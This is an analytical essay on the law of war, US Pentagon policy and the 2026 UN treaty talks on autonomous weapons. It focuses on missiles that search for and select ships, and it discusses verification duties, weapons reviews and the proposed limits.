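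Public opinion cannot settle whether an act is wrong, since majorities have approved of slavery. It matters somewhat more for arguments that depend on what people take an act to express, such as Sparrow's argument about respect. Evidence that soldiers and their families would find being killed by a machine especially insulting would support him, but Jungherr and colleagues asked what was appropriate, not what was insulting.

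They also did not ask about a weapon that errs less than a soldier, so people who gave the autonomous system a low rating may have been worried only about mistakes. A better test would tell one group that the weapon makes as many errors as soldiers do and another that it makes far fewer. If both groups objected equally, that would suggest many people object to a machine making the decision at all, though that objection could still be wrong.

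## National policy, the law of war and the treaty talks

No treaty deals specifically with weapons that choose their own targets. Governments agree that the ordinary law of war applies to these weapons but disagree about whether it already requires a person to make each targeting decision. In November 2026 they gave themselves two more years to draw up special rules, without settling whether the rules will be binding. Until then, a crew that sends a missile to search for a ship must follow law written for human attackers, along with its own government's policy.

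### What an attacker must verify

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, contains the main duties. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. Sari breaks this duty into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the law permits an attack on such a target, and confirming that the object the weapon is about to strike is the one that passed the earlier checks.

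The United States has not joined the protocol, but the duty is also customary law, which binds states outside the treaty. The protocol mostly leaves fighting between ships to the law of naval warfare. The San Remo Manual, in which experts restated that law in 1994, calls for similar precautions, so Sari's analysis largely applies to missiles fired at ships too.

An attacker has to verify each individual target. Mobile rocket launchers, for example, are military objectives, but the attacker still has to establish that a particular vehicle is a launcher and not a lorry. This duty lasts until the strike. Danish and Norwegian military manuals state that putting a target on an approved list does not fulfil the duty, because the information may go out of date, as it did at Minab.

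The law requires an attacker to do everything feasible to identify targets correctly. The states that negotiated the protocol rejected an absolute duty as unrealistic. An attacker who did everything feasible and still sank a freighter has not broken this rule. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones, which can still require a lot. In the earlier LRASM example, a target position only five minutes old cut the missile's search area to a hundredth. A crew that could easily have obtained such an update, but launched without it, would struggle to show that it did everything feasible.

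Governments disagree about how sure an attacker must be that a target is lawful. According to Sari, Norway requires this to be more likely than not, while France and Spain require "reasonable certainty". Britain gives a possible target the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is substantial. The United States asks for an honest belief based on more than speculation. Sari thinks that looking for one fixed threshold is a mistake, because the certainty an attacker needs depends on the military advantage and on the harm a misidentification could do.

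Only the Norwegian standard translates directly into a number, just over 50%. Meeting that standard guarantees little, as in the earlier invented example, where the seeker had 20 merchant ships in view and an even chance that the warship was still there.

| Seeker's threshold | Share of matches that are the warship | More likely than not? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 95% | Yes |
| Middle | 69% | Yes |
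| Loose | 33% | No |

The middle setting passes even though nearly a third of its matches would be merchant ships. A standard of "reasonable certainty" would presumably rule out that setting and might permit the strict one, although nobody has set the percentage that counts as reasonably certain.

### Whether a person has to decide

The ICRC holds that only people can determine whether an attack is lawful. An autonomous weapon selects its target after someone activates it, so on this view the user must assess beforehand the legality of every strike it might make, throughout the area and for as long as it is active. The ICRC proposes limits on area, duration and targets because nobody could assess so much in advance without them. The lawyers Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti, whom Sari cites, go further. They argue that the law requires attackers to exercise discretion, that machines cannot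 do so, and that autonomous weapons are therefore unlawful.

Jensen (2020) disagrees in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, arguing that Article 57 requires an analysis but does not reserve it to human beings, so a machine that could do it as well as a person would comply. He adds that the CCW's member states have never acknowledged an existing duty to involve a person in selecting targets, and that their views differ too widely to have created one. He quotes the legal scholar Masahiro Kurosaki, who calls the law's focus on humans "merely a product of the history" of the subject.

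The history does not strongly support either side. The negotiators of the 1970s wrote about people because only people could plan attacks, and the fact that they did not mention machines does not show that they would have accepted machines doing so.

Sari has a better argument, which is that the ICRC's position contradicts itself. When a crew launches a missile to find a ship, there is no particular ship to verify yet. If only people may verify targets, nobody can complete the verification, and every autonomous weapon is unlawful. But the ICRC and most governments do not consider them all unlawful. Sari concludes that they must give up the claim that a machine may never make a legal assessment.

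The ICRC could reply that the crew that laid a CAPTOR mine could know beforehand that anything matching its target profile in that stretch of deep water would be a hostile submarine, so they had in effect assessed every possible strike. Sari could answer that the crew had verified a category and a place rather than a submarine. The difference has little practical importance in such water, but it matters much more in a shipping lane, where some matching objects may be freighters.

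Sari argues that the duty to do everything feasible requires attackers to involve people if they could verify the target with more confidence than the machine and involving them is feasible. If waiting for them would destroy the military advantage, Sari thinks the law allows a machine to carry out all four tasks, provided that it can identify targets with enough certainty and that the benefit outweighs the likely humanitarian harm. Resolving the legal dispute therefore requires evidence about performance, which is scarcest for missiles facing hidden defences.

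Nobody can judge proportionality until the weapon has found a target. Sari sees three ways to handle this. The weapon can send its sensor data to a person, who makes the judgment. It can make the judgment itself, which current AI cannot do well enough. Or it can break off the attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians.

A missile that is out of contact cannot refer the decision to a person, so breaking off the attack is the only realistic choice. Sari warns that such a rule would severely limit a weapon's usefulness. It should be less limiting in the open ocean, where a warship may be alone, than on land. In a convoy, however, an enemy could protect a warship by keeping a merchant vessel beside it. The law forbids using civilians as shields, but an attacker cannot count on the enemy obeying. The rule would also protect the merchant vessel only if the missile could recognise it.

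### What a weapons review examines

Article 36 of the same protocol requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers must ask whether users can direct the weapon at a specific military objective, whether it causes unnecessary suffering and whether any treaty bans it. The lawyer Netta Goussac, quoted by Jensen, says states must be satisfied that weapons using AI can comply with the existing rules.

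Much depends on how closely an autonomous weapon's target profile matches the legal category of lawful targets. Sari compares two Israeli weapons. The Harpy searches for emissions that match a stored library of hostile air-defence radars, so the feature it detects is nearly the same as the one that makes the radar a lawful target. If the radar stops transmitting, the Harpy abandons the attack. The SPICE-250, a guided bomb, learns what a type of target looks like and checks its camera's view for a match. Because appearance is only a proxy for military status, reviewers need evidence of how reliably it indicates that status.

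Reviewers also need to know how buyers will use such a bomb. The operator normally assigns each SPICE-250 a target. Its maker, Rafael, lets users decide whether the bomb may attack something else if it cannot find that target, so two air forces that buy the same bomb could need different reviews.

Article 36 sets no test method or maximum error rate, and it does not require states to publish their reviews. A government could approve a ship-hunting missile for remote waters on reasonable evidence, but that evidence would not justify launching it into a busy strait. Retraining the missile's target-recognition software could also undermine the original review. Even after a weapon is approved, Article 57 still requires checks for each attack.

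### The American directive

American policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons or require manual human control of them, according to the Congressional Research Service. Supporters and critics of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on these weapons, often wrongly describe it as a ban or as a promise to keep a person in the loop. The policy does require "appropriate" human judgment, but over broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. An American government paper of 2018 calls "appropriate" a flexible term, with no single level of judgment that fits every case.

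The directive's tests are more demanding than that phrase suggests. A weapon must work as its users expect in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt and use practical countermeasures. It must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off the attack or get further input from an operator. It must be robust enough to keep the likelihood and consequences of failure low. If machine learning changes how the weapon operates, testers must test it again. Operators need training and easily understood displays.

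The directive's requirements answer many of the criticisms of autonomous missiles, at least on paper. For a weapon built to get past missile defences, the hardest requirement to meet is testing against adaptive opponents, because testers can only guess at much of the defence. The directive does not specify how many tests are enough or how small the risk of a wrong engagement must be.

Senior officials must normally approve a weapon that the Pentagon classes as autonomous twice, in addition to the ordinary weapons review. The under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it before formal development begins. The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and the vice chairman must then approve it before it enters service. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for an "urgent military need".

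The directive does not cover cyber weapons, mines, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions or munitions that an operator steers by hand. It also does not require senior review for semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode, or for automatic guns that defend a ship under human supervision. So if the Pentagon classifies a ship-hunting missile as semi-autonomous because its operators pick the flotilla, the missile may not need senior review even though it selects which ship to hit.

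Congress has mostly asked for information. The Pentagon must tell the defence committees within 30 days if it changes the directive, and must explain why. It must also send them a yearly report on approved and deployed autonomous weapons until the end of 2029. A law for the 2026 fiscal year also requires it to report any waiver. The Pentagon can still relax the policy without permission from Congress, but these duties make it harder to do so quietly.

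### Washington's changes and objections in 2026

President Trump's memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive by September 3. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* describes the memorandum as an order that speeds up the adoption of AI and reverses several of the Biden administration's oversight requirements. There is a reasonable case for the yearly reviews it also orders, because the technology has changed a great deal since 2023. The short deadline is harder to defend, because the directive's main purpose is to make officials slow down and check.

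Senator Ruben Gallego, a Marine Corps veteran, objected a week later in a letter to Hegseth. Gallego (2026) quoted the memorandum's aim of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire. He was also concerned that an enemy might trick an American weapon into killing civilians in an allied country, which might then close its bases or airspace to American forces. That would help the enemy more than destroying the weapon would. Gallego asked whether the Pentagon had studied this danger and whether it had briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their territory.

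The risk he describes is plausible because deceiving a recogniser can be easier than defeating the force that uses it. This risk should also give people who care mainly about military advantage a reason to support thorough testing.

The Senate Armed Services Committee had finished its draft of the yearly defence bill two days before his letter. The draft would turn much of the directive into law and add requirements to it. According to the Arms Control Association, autonomous systems would have to:

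- allow human supervision and include a way to intervene or end an attack;
- have a fail-safe that restores manual control;
- give their controllers enough data to monitor them;
- keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target.

The Pentagon would also have to keep a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This could help fill the largest gap in the service record if units report honestly and record how often they use each weapon. DOT&E would check that weapons work against adaptive opponents, although the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

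Read strictly, the supervision requirement would rule out a missile designed to lose contact. But a missile with a data link "allows" supervision even if the enemy jams the link as soon as the missile approaches. A weapon could therefore satisfy a rule about design even if nobody can supervise it during its approach, when supervision matters. The draft would be clearer if it specified what the missile must do after losing contact.

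The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technologies and proposed a separate command for robots and autonomous systems to handle training, doctrine and operational use. The provisions on human judgment came largely from a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the Republican majority accepted them into the draft. A committee draft becomes law only if both houses of Congress pass it and the president signs it.

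### Russia, China and Britain

Other governments explained their positions at a September meeting in Geneva to prepare for the November conference. A machine-made transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, records that Russia sees no convincing reason for new restrictions or bans. Russia accepts that the law of war fully applies to autonomous weapons and calls human control important, but it wants each state to decide what form that control takes. It also argues that the weapons could reduce harm.

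Britain has long defended existing law too. According to Jensen, it told the Geneva talks in 2019 that nobody had produced clear evidence that the law was inadequate. Weapons that could not meet the law's standards would remain illegal to use. Britain thinks human control comes from many safeguards working together, from a weapon's design to its use, and that looking only at the moment of target selection misses most of them. This is a fuller account of control than Russia's, but it does not settle whether anyone can correct the missile's final choice of target.

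China said less in September. It supported the continued development of rules within the CCW and asked for a mandate everyone could accept, which is compatible with a binding treaty or something much weaker. None of the three statements would require a person to approve each attack.

The United States has also promoted a voluntary alternative, a political declaration of November 2023 on the responsible military use of AI. By late November 2024, 58 states had endorsed it.

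### What the expert group agreed

Under the CCW, a group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons since 2017. In 2023 the member states told the group to draft, by consensus, the elements of an agreement without deciding in advance whether it would be a treaty (United Nations, 2025). The experts met for 30 days over three years and adopted their report on September 4, 2026. The Dutch foreign minister, whose country chaired the talks, said that 128 states were in agreement, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

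The chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told the September meeting that the text describes what an autonomous weapon is, confirms that the law of war applies, and requires human judgment and control to ensure that users obey that law. The text also covers ways to reduce risk and assign responsibility, and requires that people can understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances.

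According to Sari's account of the June draft, states had strengthened one sentence to say that autonomous weapons "must only", rather than "may only", be used in accordance with the law of war. The draft called for an appropriate level of human judgment and control, which depended on the situation and did not have to be constant or direct. It also said that a weapon's critical functions should be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

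Reliability may have been dropped from the text in the final week. According to heise online's German report *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter*, the September text lacks traceability, predictability and reliability. Austria told the September meeting that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. Such changes were easy to make because, under the working rule in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the previous December, nothing had reached consensus until everything had.

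Governments also disagree about what the agreed wording requires states to do. In remarks transcribed by the United Nations, Turkey insisted that the references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard and do not require constant human control. It added that the text should not become the basis for a binding agreement, whereas Austria wanted to use it to negotiate one.

### The November conference

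The CCW's member states hold a review conference every five years, and the seventh met in Geneva from November 16 until the early hours of November 21. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called for a binding treaty by the end of 2026. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate from the experts' text, 66 of them CCW members. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch and two other groups called for a mandate to negotiate a treaty within one year.

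In October, 163 of the UN's 193 members called for negotiations on an instrument on autonomous weapons, according to the ICRC. They did so through a resolution in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. A state can want negotiations and still oppose prohibiting most of these weapons, so heise's headline that 163 states want a ban goes too far. Assembly resolutions also do not oblige states to negotiate.

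The conference gave the expert group two years to "elaborate" an instrument. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, some delegations had rejected the word "negotiate". The group will recommend a legal form for the instrument, and a binding protocol remains possible. Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, said governments would choose the form at the end of the two years.

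The United States had wanted five years, according to heise, and rejects binding rules in principle, as do Russia and Israel. Russia also used the consensus rule to block much of the conference's ordinary business, including its review of how well states observe the CCW's existing protocols.

The German Foreign Office told heise that Germany was ready to negotiate a binding protocol that everyone could accept, but would not rule out another kind of mandate. It said it and partners such as France were promoting a two-part approach that would ban weapons entirely outside human control and regulate other weapons with autonomous functions. The ban might have little effect, because a missile whose crew sets its search area and target profile is not entirely outside human control, even if nobody can communicate with it after launch.

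Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" because it at least set a deadline, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and its director warned that delay puts civilians at risk. The warning also appears in Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

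Both reactions are partly justified. Working on an instrument goes further than discussing what it might contain. But any member can still block the result in 2028, and some of the states most opposed to binding rules have the most advanced missiles.

Supporters of a treaty could also leave the CCW talks and negotiate without the countries that oppose one. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did this after the CCW's 1996 rules disappointed them, and produced the Ottawa treaty a year later. The United States, Russia and China never joined it. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might make the weapons less respectable, but it would not bind the countries most likely to build missiles that can penetrate advanced defences.

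### What the proposals would mean for a ship-hunting missile

The ICRC (2026), which has also proposed a ban on autonomous weapons aimed at people, recommended in August that states limit other autonomous weapons to targets that are military "by nature". A warship always meets that description. A merchant ship carrying ammunition may be a lawful target, but only because of how the enemy is using it, so the proposal would bar an autonomous weapon from choosing it. The table compares this proposal with the American directive of 2023 and the June draft of the experts' text. It assumes that the missile is out of contact after launch.

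| Order given to the missile | American directive | Experts' June draft | ICRC proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sink this particular ship | Semi-autonomous, if the crew's procedures keep other ships out of the seeker's view | Not an autonomous weapon | Not an autonomous weapon, if it strikes only that ship |
| Sink any warship in this flotilla | Semi-autonomous | Not an autonomous weapon | Permitted within limits |
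| Sink any warship in this area | Autonomous, so it needs senior review | Permitted with appropriate human judgment and control | Permitted within limits |
| Sink any ship carrying arms in this area | Autonomous, so it needs senior review | Permitted with appropriate human judgment and control | Banned |

The June draft excludes a weapon if the people responsible for the attack determine the "specific target or group of targets". It therefore has the same weakness as the American directive, because its rules do not apply to a missile that picks one ship from a chosen flotilla.

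The ICRC would also ban any autonomous weapon whose effects its users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. This could prohibit a missile that uses machine learning to recognise targets, even if it attacked only warships, particularly if it had to search unfamiliar waters behind an untested defence. A government could argue that its tests were sufficient, and the proposal sets no numerical threshold for sufficiency.

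None of these texts sets a measurable standard of reliability. Terms such as "adequately" reliable, "sufficiently" robust and "appropriate" control leave the government that owns the weapon to decide how much is enough. The CCW's members can agree on numbers when they want to, as they did with the 90% self-destruction rate in the convention's mine rules. An army can check that rate by testing as few as 29 mines.

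A limit on wrong engagements would be harder to write, because states would have to agree on exactly what to measure, in which waters, and what counts as a realistic test. It would also be harder to check, because even a limit of 1% per launch would take about ten times as many error-free trials as the mine rule.

Limits on how far and how long a missile may search, and on how old the last sighting of the target may be, would be easier to put into numbers. A navy could build the search limits into its missiles and make the age limit a condition of launch, without first agreeing with anyone on how well the seeker recognises ships. Other states would still have trouble checking that it had done so, as they would with any rule about a missile's software.
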